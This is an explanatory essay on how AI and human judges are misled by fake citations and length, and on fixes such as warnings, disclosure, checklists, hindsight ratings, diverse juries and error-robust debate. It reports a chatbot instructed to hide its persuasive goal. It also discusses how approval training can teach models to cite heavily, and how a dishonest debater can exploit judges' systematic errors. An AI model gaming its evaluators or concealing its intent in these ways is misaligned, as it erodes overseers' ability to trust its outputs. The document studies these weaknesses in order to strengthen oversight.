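The warning worked best for all three. It corrected 62 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while self-critique corrected only 28. The critic often recognised that a citation was false but decided that the verdict was unbiased. One question was about the link that Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. The critic noted that the paper was fraudulent, but accepted the verdict in the paper's favour because the chosen answer addressed the question more directly.

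These gains don't show that the judges became better at using citations, because the fake citations were always on the wrong answer. A judge could have scored 100% by always rejecting the answer that cited a study, a rule that would score zero if the citations were always on the right answer.

In a further test, the critic looked for "any systematic bias" without being told which kind, and Claude's accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%. It reached 84.4% when the instructions named the bias. Naming the bias therefore seems to have helped more than the extra reasoning, but in this test the name also hinted at which answer was wrong. In AuthorityBench, where both true and false claims carried citations, invented citations made some models reject more of both.

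The pattern was different for length. On school mathematics problems, self-critique raised accuracy from 94.0% to 98.6% for Claude and from 76.4% to 91.6% for Gemma. A warning helped Claude slightly and lowered Gemma's accuracy by one percentage point. Self-critique may have helped the judges find the actual error because they can rework a mathematics problem, whereas they can't open an invented study to check it.

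The trained detector also improved accuracy on length, one of the four biases it was trained on. But on the three kinds of bias it wasn't trained on, it lowered accuracy in five of nine cases, mostly by small amounts. Critiques also require extra computation for every answer, whereas a warning adds only a few sentences to the instructions.

### Telling people what the adviser wants

For people, the equivalent of a warning is disclosure that an adviser is arguing for one side. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested this with 1,500 UK adults in July 2026. Each talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was instructed to present facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

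One group received no disclosure. A second saw a prominent label saying that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the order not to reveal its goal.

| Disclosure | Increase in support (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 points |

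The label made almost no difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Disclosing the intent and instructions lowered persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), and by almost the same amount compared with no disclosure (0.25 standard deviations).

The chatbot wasn't told about the disclosure, so it couldn't have changed its arguments in response. People who saw its instructions found it more manipulative and said they argued against it more in their heads. They also sent slightly more messages than the group without a disclosure, so they hadn't just ended the conversation sooner. In Catapano's experiments, giving many arguments made a writer seem both more expert and more biased, and disclosure probably strengthens the impression of bias.

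The published results don't separate true claims from false ones, but a rough calculation suggests that people discounted both. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, 19% of claims were inaccurate. If that share held here and every claim persuaded equally, ignoring only the false claims would have cut persuasion by about 2.5 points, well below the observed range. GPT-4o's inaccurate share was 38% when instructed to use facts, which would imply a cut of 5.0 points. That is within the range, but only if people rejected every false claim and no true one. In the 2026 political study, people could barely tell accurate partners from inaccurate ones.

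So disclosure probably made people more sceptical in general. This can still be an improvement if they had trusted the chatbot too much, since evidence chosen by an advocate deserves less weight. But a warning attached to every AI answer would also make people doubt the correct answer to the warfarin question. A fair test would use questions with known answers and have the chatbot argue for the right answer half the time.

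The effect might also fade as people get used to the disclosure. The experiment did not separately test the intent, the method and the order to conceal them, so that order may account for much of the distrust. An ordinary assistant is under no such order, so there is none to disclose. If training on approval has taught it to cite heavily, its developer may not know.

If some raters become harsher than others, a developer can correct for that separately. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses statistical models from educational testing to separate an answer's quality from a rater's general severity, which makes scores from strict and lenient raters comparable. The correction can't remove a preference for citations that all the raters share, because they would all score the preferred answers higher.

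### Checklists and hindsight

A checklist makes the judge answer specific questions before giving a verdict. In the warfarin case, the patient could ask whether the people in the cited trials were also taking a blood thinner. If the patient could find out, this would expose the flaw in all twenty papers. A checklist whose only question was whether the response cited enough sources would make the problem worse.

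In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested a simple correction using answers with deliberate flaws. Judges who gave one overall verdict rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then asked for separate ratings of different qualities, including accuracy. This improved AI judges' evaluations, particularly of factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve those of crowd-workers. Separate ratings can stop a polished style from offsetting an error the judge has noticed, but they can't supply knowledge the judge lacks.

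Another possible item is a reason why the answer might be wrong. In Koriat and colleagues' experiment, this made people less overconfident, but they had already chosen their answers, so it didn't make their choices more accurate.

Feedback can do more, as long as the judge learns the correct answer. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people followed an assistant that was always right more than one that was always wrong, but only when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. This feedback raised trust in the first assistant and lowered it in the second. But both assistants were consistent, and it would be much harder to learn when to trust one that is usually right and occasionally wrong.

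Developers could also delay the rating. Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a rating given straight after an answer depends on what the rater expects to happen, and that the answer can distort this expectation. They therefore showed raters a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. They found that in tasks such as shopping advice, models trained on these delayed ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ones.

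Hindsight helps most when right and wrong answers usually lead to visibly different results. A shopper soon finds out whether a product has the promised feature, but medical outcomes are less clear. Suppose 4% of patients who take ibuprofen for back pain while on warfarin have a serious bleed within a month. The other 96% may rate the dangerous advice highly because their backs felt better. A simulation could show the rare bleed, but only if the model running it has learned that the drugs interact.

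### Juries

If individual judges can't correct themselves, a group might outvote their errors. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could limit this. Adding jurors who share the same bias would not remove the error.

Diversity among jurors matters because a majority vote can amplify an error they share. Suppose seven jurors vote independently, and each accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The majority accepts 97% of right answers and 71% of wrong ones. Accuracy on an even mix rises slightly, from 60% to 63%, but the false positive rate also rises, because each juror accepts a wrong answer more than half the time. If four of the seven are less impressed by volume and accept only 30% of wrong answers, the majority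 accepts 34% of them.

Real judges' errors are rarely independent. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI models as judges, gives a formula for how much a panel's error varies. With K judges, an error rate of ε for each and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance is proportional to

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] ÷ K

If ρ is 0.5, seven judges reduce this variance only as much as 1.75 independent judges would, and an unlimited number would reduce it only as much as two independent judges. In the study's tests, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

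*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this correlation in panels of identical AI judges. Predictions of panel accuracy that assumed the judges were independent were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points. Allowing for the correlation reduced the typical error to less than one point.

Using different models doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected errors that one AI judge had made with high confidence. A panel of three models from other developers gave the same wrong answer on 82 of 83. Answers were counted as wrong when they disagreed with the test's labels, and some of those labels may themselves be wrong.

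Better ways of combining scores don't correct a bias that most of the judges share. *RoPoLL* shows that a single faulty judge can distort a simple average without limit, and proposes a method that tolerates faults in up to half the panel. But if most of the judges favour heavily cited answers, the judge who doesn't will look like the outlier. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding test scenarios or generated answers can't eliminate AI judges' systematic biases either.

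In Carro and colleagues' own panels, discussion helped large mixed panels but not panels of identical models, which fits the argument for diversity in one respect. They also found that, for people who had read a debate, keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. Filtering by confidence might work less well against volume, because in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, long explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

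Another approach accepts that judges will sometimes be wrong and requires arguments to hold despite their errors. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. In the proposed debate, the opponent may change up to that share of the human's answers. With debaters of unlimited ability, the side defending a claim can win only if its argument still holds after those changes.

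This would stop a debater from winning through a few questions on which people overrate a long list of references. It would also reject correct arguments that depend on a few human answers, so some of the added safety comes from accepting fewer arguments. Researchers would have to justify their value for ε. People might be wrong on only 2% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the debate towards those questions. The relevant error rate is therefore the one on the questions debaters ask, which researchers can measure only where they have a better way to find the right answer.
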